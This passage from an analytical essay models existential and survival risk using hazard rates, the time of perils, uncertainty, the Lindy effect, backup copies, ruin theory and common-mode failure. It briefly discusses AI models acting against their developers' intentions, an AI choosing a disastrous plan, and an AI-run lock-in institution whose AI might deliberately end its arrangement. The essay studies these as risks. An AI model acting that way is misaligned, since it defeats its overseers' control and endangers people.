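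Technology may create risk both through the level it has reached and through the act of developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that the hazard depends only on the level. If technology then stopped advancing for good, the hazard would stay constant and eventual extinction would be certain, so a civilisation would do better to pass through dangerous levels quickly. But if the danger comes from developing something new, such as a pathogen in a laboratory, it stops when development stops. If that hazard is proportional to the speed of development, speed makes no direct difference to the total risk, because going twice as fast doubles the hazard for half the time.

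They also give an example in which faster technological growth turns a finite cumulative hazard into an infinite one. The hazard at time t is (1 + t)^(k−2), where a larger k means faster growth, and policy doesn't respond to the change in growth. When k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of lasting forever. When k is 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite, so the chance is zero.

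Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes two sources of danger from AI. A model in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions, or to help someone misuse it, so the danger builds up month by month. Training a stronger model is also dangerous in itself, whatever the pace. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), considers a scenario in which a rapid 18-month advance in AI carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and assumes that half of this hazard comes from each source. Pausing development would stop the hazard from training stronger models, but the hazard from running existing ones would continue.

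Two commenters on an online forum disagreed over whether a very powerful AI would pose a one-time risk or a compounding one. The first thought that the AI might kill everyone, but that if it didn't, its values would probably stay stable and people would live long lives. The second saw several ways for the danger to compound. The AI might build more advanced successors and make the same kind of mistake that its human designers could have made. An unfamiliar problem might one day tip it into a runaway loop. Or it might always have a small chance of choosing a disastrous plan, and eventually act on one.

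Successors are a series of transitions, and their total danger depends on how quickly the designers improve. If the first has a 5% chance of going wrong and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the chance that any of them ever goes wrong is about 10%. A fixed daily chance of choosing a disastrous plan is a constant state risk, which makes disaster certain eventually. So the first commenter is right only if the AI's values are stable enough for its daily chance of going wrong to keep falling. Calling the danger a one-time event assumes this stability.

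### The time of perils

Some writers think humanity's own hazard will fall steeply if people survive the next few centuries. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace this view to the philosopher Derek Parfit, the astronomer Carl Sagan and Toby Ord. Sagan imagined that many civilisations discover technologies able to destroy their worlds. Those that learn to restrain themselves get through what he called the "time of perils", and the rest perish. Ord agrees with Sagan that humanity has gained power faster than wisdom.

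*High risk, low reward* puts the view into a formula. The risk is r per century during a perilous period of N centuries, then drops permanently to a much lower level. Suppose r is 20%, the perilous period lasts two centuries, and the later risk is 0.1% per century. Cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. (The paper's text gives 160, but its table and formula give 16.) If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive until the safe period.

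The paper compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving, and it makes sense to spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts for a year, survival is practically impossible, and the person might do better to enjoy the time left.

However short the time of perils is, humanity has no chance of lasting forever if the later risk stays constant above zero. At 0.1% per century, humanity would have a half-life of about 69,000 years after reaching safety. The hypothesis in this form implies a long future, but a chance of lasting forever would require the later risk to keep falling fast enough.

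Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall even that far. Pessimists think that humanity is in danger now because it has invented such destructive technologies, and future inventions may be more destructive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes scenarios in which the hazard of extinction rises over time. In one, the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by a steady amount each year as AI makes the economy grow exponentially. In another, it rises towards an upper limit. Both lead to certain extinction unless people intervene.

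Thorstad does not expect greater wisdom to bring the risk down far enough either. A single government uniting the world's nations would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as a large nation has now, so it might care up to twenty times as much about extinction. But a fall from 20% to 0.1% per century is a 200-fold cut. He also has doubts about an economic model in which richer societies choose to buy more safety.

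Settling other planets would mostly protect humanity from natural disasters, which Ord thinks have a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying it in the next century, compared with one in six for all causes. Thorstad accepts that people spread over many star systems might have years of warning before a catastrophe reached them. But spreading that far would take many millennia, and the pessimists' argument depends on the perils ending soon.

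Some of his readers reply that the alternatives are just as surprising. Humanity has survived for a very long time, so the risk must have been low for most of its history. If the risk is high now, it will either stay high or come back down, and they see no reason to think a fall is much less likely. Others answer that a rising trend, or a rare and lasting jump in risk, would keep it high. History alone can't settle this, because so much depends on technologies that nobody has built yet.

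Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage such risks. That entity would itself be a guardian with a hazard to reduce, so its success would not show that hazards fall without effort.

### What makes the hazard fall

A falling hazard weakens the argument for endless spending on safety only if it falls whether or not the agent spends anything. Imagine that the river is slowly changing course and moving away from the vault, so that the flood hazard halves every century by itself. If H is the cumulative hazard still to come, the most that further spending can add to the chance of lasting forever is, much as for a task with a deadline,

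1 − e^(−H)

Removing all the remaining danger at the start would raise the tablet's chance of lasting forever by 25 percentage points. If the tablet survives five centuries, the gain would be 0.9 of a point, and after ten centuries it would be 0.03 of a point. For a keeper who also prints books, and values the tablet's lasting forever as much as a million of them, removing all the danger left after twenty centuries would be worth about a quarter of a book. Such a keeper would therefore go back to printing in the end.

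The cap on the probability matters less to a keeper who values every year equally, because even an unlikely loss would take away the whole remaining future. After ten centuries, perfect protection would still add about 280 expected years over the following million years, and 280,000 over the following billion. With no end date, the expected gain has no upper limit, even though the cap is very small.

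The river might stay where it is, however, and the hazard might halve every century only because the keeper keeps raising the walls. If the keeper stopped after five centuries, the hazard would stay at about 1 in 16,000 per year. The tablet would have a half-life of some 11,000 years from then on, and no chance of lasting forever. In this case the falling hazard is a result of the drive for more safety, and so it can't be a reason to think the drive will stop. (A hazard can also merely seem to fall, as a keeper who began with little idea of the danger learns from the tablet's long survival that it was probably low all along.)

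So the useful test is whether the hazard would keep falling if the agent stopped spending resources to reduce it. It may do so more slowly, as in Gan's scenario. During a pause in AI development, the danger from existing models falls by 64% a year as safety research builds up knowledge. If the pause and the research went on forever, the total danger would equal about 12 months at the starting level. But half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power in Gan's model. Without that computing power, the hazard would fall half as fast, and the total would be about 23 months. The chance of lasting forever is above zero either way, but the computing power halves the danger still to come.

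If a guardian's hazard falls only through its own work, the convergence condition determines how slowly it can reduce the hazard and still have any chance of success. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objected that living forever would require completely new ways of preventing death at an ever faster rate. The condition is less demanding, since each halving of the hazard can take 1.9 times as long as the last, which lets the guardian slow down as long as it never stops reducing the hazard.

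Eubanks reaches a similar conclusion about a single intelligent subject that can't copy itself. He imagines a game in which the subject has learned that it can safely act on every odd-numbered turn. The rule works until turn 999, when acting is fatal. Because any rule drawn from past experience may fail, the subject has to keep looking for wider patterns. Eubanks expects it to spend much of its time observing, experimenting and revising its theories.

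## What if the agent does not know its hazard rate?

An agent's estimate of a risk can fall every year even though the risk itself stays the same. Suppose the keeper has lost the flood records and does not know whether the vault stands on a flood plain, where the tablet's yearly risk is 1%, or on high ground, where it is 0.01%. The keeper thinks the two equally likely, and the true risk does not change over time.

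Given what the keeper knows, the tablet has about a 45% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The keeper should get this figure by averaging the tablet's chances of survival at the two sites, which are almost zero on the flood plain and 90% on high ground. Averaging the two risks instead gives 0.505% per year, and at that constant risk the tablet would have a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 years. That calculation treats the vault as if it moved to a randomly chosen site every year.

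Each year without a loss also makes the flood plain less believable, as the table shows.

| Years survived | Chance that the vault is on the flood plain | Apparent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.505% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.277% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.017% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.010% |

The apparent risk, which is the chance of loss in the coming year given everything the keeper knows, falls fiftyfold in a thousand years, although the river and the vault are no safer. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) calls such a change evidential rather than causal, because what changes is the observer's knowledge, not the object.

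### The frail go first

Demographers find the same effect in populations. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) develops life tables for people who differ in "frailty", a multiplier on a person's hazard at every age. Frail people tend to die earlier, so the survivors are less frail on average, and the group's death rate rises more slowly than any member's hazard.

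When members of a group have different but constant hazards, the group's hazard falls because those at highest risk tend to be lost first. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. The same decline would appear whether prisoners reformed gradually or some had reformed on the day of release and the rest never would, each with a constant hazard. Someone watching a thousand vaults could similarly credit better locks for a falling loss rate when the river had destroyed the badly placed vaults first.

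*Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) collects the formulas. When individual hazards are constant, the group's hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among the survivors. The fall is therefore fastest when the survivors still differ widely, and it stops once they are all alike, which for the keeper's two theories happens at 0.01%.

A keeper may have a whole range of possible rates in mind instead of two. A convenient choice is the *gamma distribution*, which gives each hazard rate h a weight proportional to h^(a−1) × e^(−bh). The number a sets the shape of the curve, b is a number of years, and the average rate is a/b. Surviving t years multiplies the weight on each rate by e^(−ht), the chance of surviving that long at that rate. This turns e^(−bh) into e^(−(b+t)h), so the keeper's beliefs keep the same form with b + t in place of b. The apparent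 hazard after t years is then

a/(b + t)

and the chance of surviving t years is

(b/(b + t))^a

If a = 1 and b = 1,000 years, the average rate is 0.1% per year, the tablet's original hazard. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is then 50%, compared with 37% when the keeper knows the rate is 0.1%. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is 9%, compared with 0.005%.

### Is loss still certain?

The cumulative hazard grows without limit in both examples. In the two-site case, the apparent risk never drops below 0.01%. In the gamma case, the apparent risk falls forever, but only about as fast as 1/t, which is too slow for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. The gamma distribution allows rates arbitrarily close to zero, but it assigns no probability to a rate of exactly zero.

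An agent unsure of its hazard rate can work out the chance of lasting forever under each possibility, e^(−H(∞)), and average these chances, weighting each by the probability of that possibility. A constant hazard above zero adds nothing to the average. A hazard of exactly zero adds its whole probability, and a hazard that falls fast enough adds part of its probability. Suppose the keeper gives a 1% chance that the vault stands above any possible flood and the tablet faces no other danger. The keeper also gives a 10% chance that the river is moving away and the hazard halves every century, as in the earlier example where the tablet had a 75% chance of lasting forever. The remaining 89% goes to constant hazards above zero. The tablet's chance of lasting forever is then 1% + (10% × 75%) = 8.5%.

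So anyone who says that loss is certain must assign zero probability to the hazard being zero or falling fast enough to leave a chance of lasting forever. There are good reasons to make that probability very low, since a single persistent risk, such as a comet strike, would rule out both possibilities. But if someone starts at zero, no evidence can raise their estimate. A keeper who starts with a 1% belief in perfect safety and a 99% belief in a 0.1% yearly risk will be 60% sure of perfect safety if the tablet lasts 5,000 years, and 99.6% sure if it lasts 10,000. Ord similarly notes that when a thing has some chance of lasting forever, that chance grows with its age.

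So nobody knows that a real object is certain to be lost. The correction might be tiny, though. If a keeper thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance of perfect safety, the theorem no longer applies, but the keeper still has almost no reason to expect the object to last forever.

### What a long past says about the future

Most people would expect a book that has been in print for three hundred years to stay in print longer than one that has been in print for three. This expectation reflects the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of some kinds of thing to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. In its best-known form, the expected future is as long as the past. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, contrasts technologies, which he thinks follow the pattern, with people, whose hazard rises with age, and atoms, whose hazard is constant. Lifetimes that follow the pattern exactly have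 a hazard of c/t, where t is age and c is a constant. This hazard falls with age, but too slowly to leave any chance of lasting forever.

Nassim Taleb has explained the Lindy effect by saying that things that show it grow more robust under stress. Ord shows that not knowing the hazard rate is enough to produce the effect. If the hazard is constant but unknown, and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, then after a long survival time t the apparent hazard approaches 1/t, and the thing has an even chance of lasting as long again. Pierre-Simon Laplace found a version of this two centuries ago, using an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. If each ball is returned to the urn after it is drawn, and the first n are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). By that rule, a tablet that has survived 1,000 years has a 1-in-1,002 chance of being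 lost in the next year.

An object's expected remaining lifetime can lengthen the longer it survives, even while it decays. This happens if the hazard grows as any fixed power of age and only its scale is unknown, so the keeper of a crumbling tablet could rightly become more hopeful about it. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life. It also fades if the hazard is certain to exceed some fixed level.

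The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar rule without mentioning hazards. He first used it in 1969 on the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Assuming that his visit fell in the middle half of the wall's life, he predicted that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) gives a version with 95% confidence. If there is nothing special about the moment of observation, there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of a thing's life, and therefore that the thing's future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott reports that this held for about 94.5% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day he published the idea in 1993. He wouldn't use the rule when the moment of observation is special, as it is at a wedding, where guests have come to see the marriage begin.

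Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that the rule is trivially true of a random collection but gives no information about a particular thing whose age is known. About half the dogs in any large random sample are in the first half of their lives, but nobody should expect a given old dog to have an even chance of doubling its age. Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. Gott replies that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that lifespan data, where they exist, may give better estimates.

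That answer concedes most of the points that matter to the keeper, who has one tablet and knows its age. Caves accepts the rule as the best available bet when nobody can identify any relevant time scale, and Ord says it depends on knowing nothing else. The rule therefore doesn't apply if the keeper knows how often the river floods or how fast the stone weathers.

### Humanity's record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use a survival record more cautiously, asking which constant rates of natural extinction would make humanity's record implausible. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A risk of 1 in 14,000 per year would give a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so they almost rule it out. A risk of 1 in 87,000 per year would give a one-in-ten chance. If the record starts instead with the genus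 *Homo*, two million years ago, a risk of about 1 in 870,000 per year would give the same one-in-ten chance.

Other writers tend to quote the last figure, which is the least secure. The probability that the risk is lower than this figure isn't necessarily 90%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was to begin with. The figure also relies on the survival of the genus *Homo*, in which several species, including *Homo erectus*, died out. The highest estimate the paper cites for typical mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year, which is below the two looser bounds but above the tightest one.

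An upper bound also can't show that a risk is zero. Two million years of survival are almost as likely with an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year as with no risk, but that small risk makes extinction certain eventually. In general, a record of t years gives very little evidence about hazards far below 1/t, and those hazards determine whether anything lasts much longer than it already has.

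A record can also mislead because nobody survives to report one that ended in extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have destroyed all observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this with four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If that ability arrives through a single chance event, their bounds change by less than a factor of two, however rare the event is. This is because, when extinction is frequent, the species that survive long enough to do science are mostly those that developed it quickly, and they would see a short record. The bounds fail only if early arrival is practically impossible, for instance because science always takes almost exactly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible,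 partly because modern behaviour appeared in some human groups more than 100,000 years before others.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the worry is misplaced altogether, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they couldn't have had different evidence. He compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who looks for centenarians on the diet learns nothing from the fact that they all reached 100, but one who picks young people on it at random and finds that they all reach 100 learns a great deal.

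Suppose masons carved 10,000 tablets, all with the same unknown hazard, and the keeper went looking for one that was 5,000 years old. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, about 67 would have lasted that long, so finding one is no evidence of a lower risk. It does rule out a risk of 1%, at which none would be left. But if the masons had carved only one tablet, it would have had a 1-in-150 chance of surviving at 0.1%, so its survival would give the keeper good reason to think the risk was lower. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is real evidence of low risk, and that I-am-here reasoning does not cancel it. Evidence that doesn't depend on human survival also supports at least the looser bounds on the risk. For example, asteroids more than five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years.

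A long survival record does not limit the risk from new dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their bounds only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. By that estimate, if one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction in that single year was more than four times their most conservative bound. Similarly, if someone builds a dam upstream of a vault that has stood for 5,000 years, the keeper can still use the vault's record to bound the old hazards, but must add a separate hazard for the dam.

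### What uncertainty does to spending

A keeper who counts every year equally but is unsure of the risk gives more weight to the safer possibilities, because they contribute most of the expected life. In the two-site example, the tablet's mean life is 100 years on the flood plain and 10,000 on high ground, so its expected life is 5,050 years, of which 5,000 come from the high-ground case. A keeper who used the average risk would expect only 198 years.

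Suppose that lightning accounts for 0.005 percentage points of the yearly risk at either site. A lightning rod would add half a year to the tablet's mean life on the flood plain and 10,000 years on high ground. The expected gain is about 5,000 years, but a keeper who used the average risk would have estimated a gain of two years. A flood wall that halves the risk on the flood plain and does nothing on high ground adds only 50 expected years.

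A keeper with a hundred-year task would choose the flood wall, because it raises the chance of lasting the century by 12 percentage points, while the lightning rod raises it by 0.3. The agent with no end date prefers the lightning rod, which matters only if the tablet is already fairly safe.

However, uncertainty lowers the value of a temporary rescue. Vaupel and colleagues found that standard life tables overestimate how much health and safety measures raise life expectancy, because the tables ignore differences in frailty. Part of the reason is that the people a measure saves tend to be frail, with less life ahead of them than average. A watchman who prevents every loss for one year has a 0.505% chance of saving the tablet. A tablet that needs saving is 99% likely to be on the flood plain, and its expected remaining life is only 198 years. The watchman therefore adds one year, the same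 as when the keeper knows the hazard. Multiplying the 0.505% chance by the tablet's overall expected life of 5,050 years would overstate the gain as about 25 years.

Finding out where the vault stands is also useful. Suppose the keeper can move the tablet to a site that is certainly on high ground, with a 5% chance that the porters break it. Moving it without checking gives an expected life of 9,500 years. A survey would let the keeper move the tablet only if the vault is on the flood plain. This adds 250 years to the expected life, for a total of 9,750, although the survey removes no danger by itself. Waiting to see whether the tablet survives also provides information, but on the flood plain there is a 63% chance that it will be destroyed within a century.

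This keeper will want more than one survey. Once it knows that the tablet is on high ground, whether the remaining risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million matters far more than the original question did, and the keeper would need thousands of years to learn the answer from the tablet's survival alone. If the hazard rate has a gamma distribution with a ≤ 1, the expected life is infinite from the start. Ord warns that such expectations depend entirely on durations far beyond any data, which some unforeseen danger could cut short. A keeper who relies on them anyway is spending resources because of hazard rates too low for anyone to have measured.

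## How much does it cost to keep the hazard falling?

An agent can want an ever lower hazard and still need very few resources to get it. The amount it needs depends on the *cost curve*, which relates the hazard to the resources used to reduce it. The tablet's keeper may never need more than a few hillsides if safety takes few resources, but could use a whole planet if it takes many.

Suppose the keeper spends one unit of resources a year on protection, and the tablet's yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. If the risk is easy to reduce, each halving takes one more unit a year, so the hazard falls exponentially as spending rises. If it is hard to reduce, each halving requires doubling total yearly spending, so the hazard rate is a/s, where s is yearly spending and a is a constant.

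| Yearly risk | Yearly spending on the cheap curve | Yearly spending on the expensive curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 11 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 21 | a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 31 | a billion |

Whether low costs lead an agent to stop depends on what it values. A keeper who values each year equally has a reason to continue on either curve, because every extra unit doubles the tablet's expected life on the cheap curve and adds another 1,000 years on the expensive one. But a keeper who wants the tablet to last forever will soon have little left to gain if a small budget removes most of the danger.

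### Safety through copies

Backup copies are the clearest example of safety that takes few resources. They help only if a copy counts as the thing itself, and Eubanks notes that a copy of an original oil painting does not. Suppose the keeper cares about the text on the tablet, not the stone. Masons carve the text on several stones in distant places. Each stone has a 1% chance of destruction every year, independently of the others, and the keeper replaces any lost stone before the next year begins.

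The text disappears only if every stone is destroyed in the same year. With N stones, the yearly risk is 0.01^N, so each extra stone divides the risk by 100. Six stones bring it to one in a trillion, which adds up to about 1% over ten billion years. With 51 stones, the total risk is still about 1% over 10^100 years. Upkeep is light, since six stones need one replacement every 17 years on average and 51 need one every two years.

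Most of this safety comes from the repairs. If the keeper carved six stones and never replaced any, the last one would perish after about 245 years on average. Reaching an average of 1,000 years without repairs would take more than 12,000 stones.

A fixed number of stones leaves a fixed yearly risk, so the text would still perish eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong work out how fast the number must grow for the text to have a chance of lasting forever. Let μ be the yearly risk to one copy and N(t) the number of copies in year t. The chance of lasting forever is

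(1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

This product is above zero if every factor is above zero and the yearly risks μ^N(t) add up to a finite total, which is the convergence condition again. Now let the number of copies grow with the logarithm of time, N(t) = log_a(t). The risk in year t becomes

μ^(log_a(t)) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ)/ln(a)

Those risks have a finite sum if b is greater than 1, which means

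1 < a < 1/μ

Here a is the factor by which the text's age grows before the keeper adds another copy. With a 1% yearly risk, any factor below 100 is small enough. (The bare formula gives zero copies in year 1, so a real schedule has to start higher.)

For example, the keeper could start with two stones and add one whenever the text's age reaches another power of ten, with a third in year 10, a fourth in year 100, and so on. The risks over all future years would then add up to 0.1%, so the text would have a 99.9% chance of lasting forever. It would have twelve stones after ten billion years. If the keeper instead added a stone only each time the age grew a hundredfold, every stage would add the same risk, and loss would be certain.

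Even unreliable copies can preserve data forever. Eubanks considers hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing every year. An owner who starts with one drive, adds another each year and rebuilds any that fail has a 29% chance of never losing the data.

The number of copies needn't grow at all if each copy's own risk keeps falling. If that risk falls as 1/√t, the chance of losing three copies in the same year falls as 1/t^1.5, which has a finite sum. Three copies with yearly repairs are then enough. (Sandberg and Armstrong prescribe a slowly growing number in this case, because their method in effect lengthens the interval between repairs as the risk falls.)

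Error correction in computing uses similar arithmetic. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small AI model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, the solution takes more than a million moves, and a single wrong move spoils it. A model that erred once in a thousand moves would have practically no chance of solving it. The team asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led by three votes. If errors are independent, this cuts the error rate from one in a thousand per vote to one in a billion per move, and gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution. The system made no errors. For a puzzle with s moves, the lead needed grows only as ln(s), so the total cost of running the model grows as s × ln(s).

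### How long could an AI-run institution last?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, apply this kind of reasoning to institutions that pursue a fixed goal. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With enough investment, they argue, people could then build an AI-run institution that would keep to almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that this is likely.

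The institution would store its goal digitally, perhaps as whole minds that could judge new situations, and keep copies in many places. It would often reset its AI systems to versions it had already tested, and have some systems watch others for signs that their goals had changed. Finnveden and his co-authors think the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption are solid. They are less sure that AI systems could keep learning about the world without their values changing. Even so, they give at least a 20% chance that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and better than even odds if alien civilisations don't interfere.

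They also expect the institution to be able to increase its stability gradually. It might at first secure itself for a few decades, and later for a few centuries. Once it had set up the fixed infrastructure, such as a system for vetting important AIs, several more orders of magnitude of stability might take few extra resources. They add that other factors could make each further step take more resources, and they have no measurements that would settle this.

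When a reader asked how much storage it would take to preserve data for a billion years, Finnveden gave an example with five copies in different places. Each copy has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any given day, and the institution replaces a destroyed copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 10^(−15), so the data have a 99.96% chance of lasting a billion years. A sixth copy would give the same odds over a trillion years. To guard against stray errors within each copy, Finnveden would also store every bit five times. One petabyte of data would then need 25 petabytes of storage, which would be a lot for everything a civilisation recorded but little for a few crucial files.

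The result depends heavily on quick repairs. With daily replacement, the five copies would last 2.7 trillion years on average. If each replacement took 30 days, the average would be about 3.6 million years.

A 2025 forum post gives a reason to expect the institution's chosen state of affairs to end sooner. If the chance of it ending in any given year averages k, its expected duration is about 1/k years, by the same rule as the tablet's mean life. The post's guess is that k lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion, with only 50% confidence in that range. Some of the risk comes from catastrophes, and some from the AI itself, which might find a better way to pursue its goals and end the arrangement on purpose.

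The formula is right for a constant k, but it doesn't show that k must be large. At the bottom of the writer's range, the institution would last a trillion years on average, which agrees with *AGI and Lock-in*. Someone who thought the two ends of the range equally likely should still expect it to last about 500 billion years, with nearly all of that coming from the safer case. Finnveden's calculation doesn't settle k either, because it covers only separate local accidents. Their combined risk is about one in 2.7 trillion per year, and almost any danger to all five copies at once would be larger.

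### Savings that outgrow losses

Repairs need resources every year, so a keeper that runs out of money will eventually lose the text however many copies it has made. Actuaries study a similar danger in *ruin theory*, the mathematics of how insurers go bankrupt. In its standard model, the Cramér–Lundberg model, an insurer starts with a reserve u and earns premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random at an average rate λ and have an average size m.

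Belkina, Konyukhova and Kurochkin (2015), in *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models*, set out the classical results. If premiums are no higher than the average cost of claims, λm, ruin is certain. If they are higher, and very large claims are rare enough, the chance that the insurer is *ever* ruined is at most

e^(−Ru)

where R is a positive number that depends on the profit margin and the sizes of the claims. If claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, R = (c − λm)/(mc), and the exact chance of ruin is (λm/c) × e^(−Ru).

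If an insurer charges premiums 10% above the average cost of claims and starts with a reserve equal to 50 average claims, it has about a 1% chance of ever going bankrupt. Doubling the reserve reduces that to about 1 in 10,000. Each further 7.6 average claims in the starting reserve halves the risk, so this is another case where reducing the risk further costs little.

The danger never disappears, since a run of large claims could come in any year. It shrinks because the reserve tends to grow, so it takes an ever longer run of bad luck to exhaust it. For the danger to keep shrinking, premiums must exceed average claims. *Ruin probability for renewal risk models with neutral net profit condition* (Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys, 2023) gives a simplified argument that ruin is unavoidable when the two are equal, except in trivial cases with no randomness.

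A guardian can therefore achieve lasting safety through steady saving, without any new invention. But the saving can't stop at a fixed level. If the insurer paid out everything above some ceiling, a bad enough year could wipe out even a full reserve, and the chance of such a year would never fall, so ruin would eventually be certain. An agent that relies on reserves therefore has a reason to keep accumulating them without end, even though a modest margin is enough each year.

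Large claims can make this safety expensive. *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities* (2018) explains that the exponential bound requires small claims, and that heavy-tailed claims, where very large ones are less rare, follow a different formula. For instance, if the chance of a claim larger than x falls as 1/x², the chance of ruin falls only as 1/u when the reserve u is large. Each halving of the chance of ruin then requires doubling the reserve, as on the expensive curve.

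The reserve can also be a source of danger. Belkina and her co-authors consider an insurer that keeps its whole reserve in shares with an average return r and volatility v. If 2r/v² is above 1, the chance of ruin falls as u^(1 − 2r/v²), where u is the size of the reserve. With a 6% return and 20% volatility, doubling the reserve cuts the chance of ruin to a quarter. With the same return and 40% volatility, ruin is certain however large the reserve, because a fall in share prices takes the same fraction of a large reserve as of a small one.

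### When every copy fails together

A *common-mode risk* would destroy every copy or safeguard at once. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such risks to matter more in practice than the chance of separate accidents destroying every copy. Suppose a comet has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of destroying all the keeper's stones. Going from two stones to three cuts the total yearly risk from 101 in a million to 2 in a million. A fourth stone cuts it to 1.01 in a million, and further stones barely lower it.

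Partly shared risks can be much less serious. If half of the stones stand beside the same river and always perish together, ten stones give the same protection as six independent ones. Sandberg and Armstrong show that copying still takes few resources even if the keeper has to square the number of copies to make up for shared risks. The keeper would then need 36 stones in place of 6, or 2,601 in place of 51. Copying takes far more resources if the number needed grows exponentially. If each extra independent copy required doubling the number of stones, matching 51 independent stones would take about two quadrillion.

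Repairs can also fail everywhere at once. If an inspector keeps reporting lost stones as intact, the keeper won't replace them, and six stones will then last only a few centuries. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest several independent repair systems, with a further system to repair those. The systems would form a tree whose height grows very slowly. This protects against faults inside the system, but not against external events such as comet strikes.

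Some years may also be bad for every stone without being certain to destroy them all. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses a similar pattern in AI models that make many attempts at a problem. If every problem were equally hard, the chance that all attempts fail would shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. When difficulty varies, that chance can shrink more slowly, only as a power of the number of attempts, because almost every attempt at the hardest problems fails.

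For the stones, a bad year plays the part of a hard problem. Suppose each stone still has a 1% yearly risk on average, but about once in a thousand years conditions are so bad that a stone has less than a 1-in-10 chance of surviving. About once in ten thousand years, the chance is less than 1 in 100, and so on. One of Bay and Yearick's distributions fits this pattern and gives a yearly risk of losing all N stones of

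1/(99N + 1)

When the stones share bad years, six of them have a yearly risk of 1 in 595, compared with one in a trillion when they were independent. Each added stone now lowers the risk much less, so the keeper would need about ten billion stones to get back to one in a trillion.

Ecologists find both curves in their models of extinction. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reviews how the average time to extinction depends on the number of animals a habitat can support. This time grows exponentially with population size if births and deaths are independent, but only as a power of population size if strong, short-lived swings in the environment affect every animal at once. If the bad conditions last long enough, a larger population may last almost no longer than a smaller one. Simulations support the power law, although it comes from an approximation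 that is reliable only for populations already close to the extinction threshold.

AI systems that check each other's work may share many weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of three AI models, including the now old GPT-4o, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts is as informative as averaging about 1.2 independent ones, and averaging more can raise that number to at most 1.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one multiple-choice dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so better models may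 not solve the problem.

Shared errors also seriously threatened the million-move Towers of Hanoi solution. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted removed some of these errors. Such fixes can make safeguards more independent, but someone has to discover what the safeguards have in common.

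### Opponents who respond

Unlike a flood, an opponent may grow stronger when the keeper builds a wall. A large collection of copies may also attract attackers. If an opponent's strength grows at the same rate as the keeper's, and the hazard depends on the ratio between them, the keeper can spend more every year without becoming any safer.

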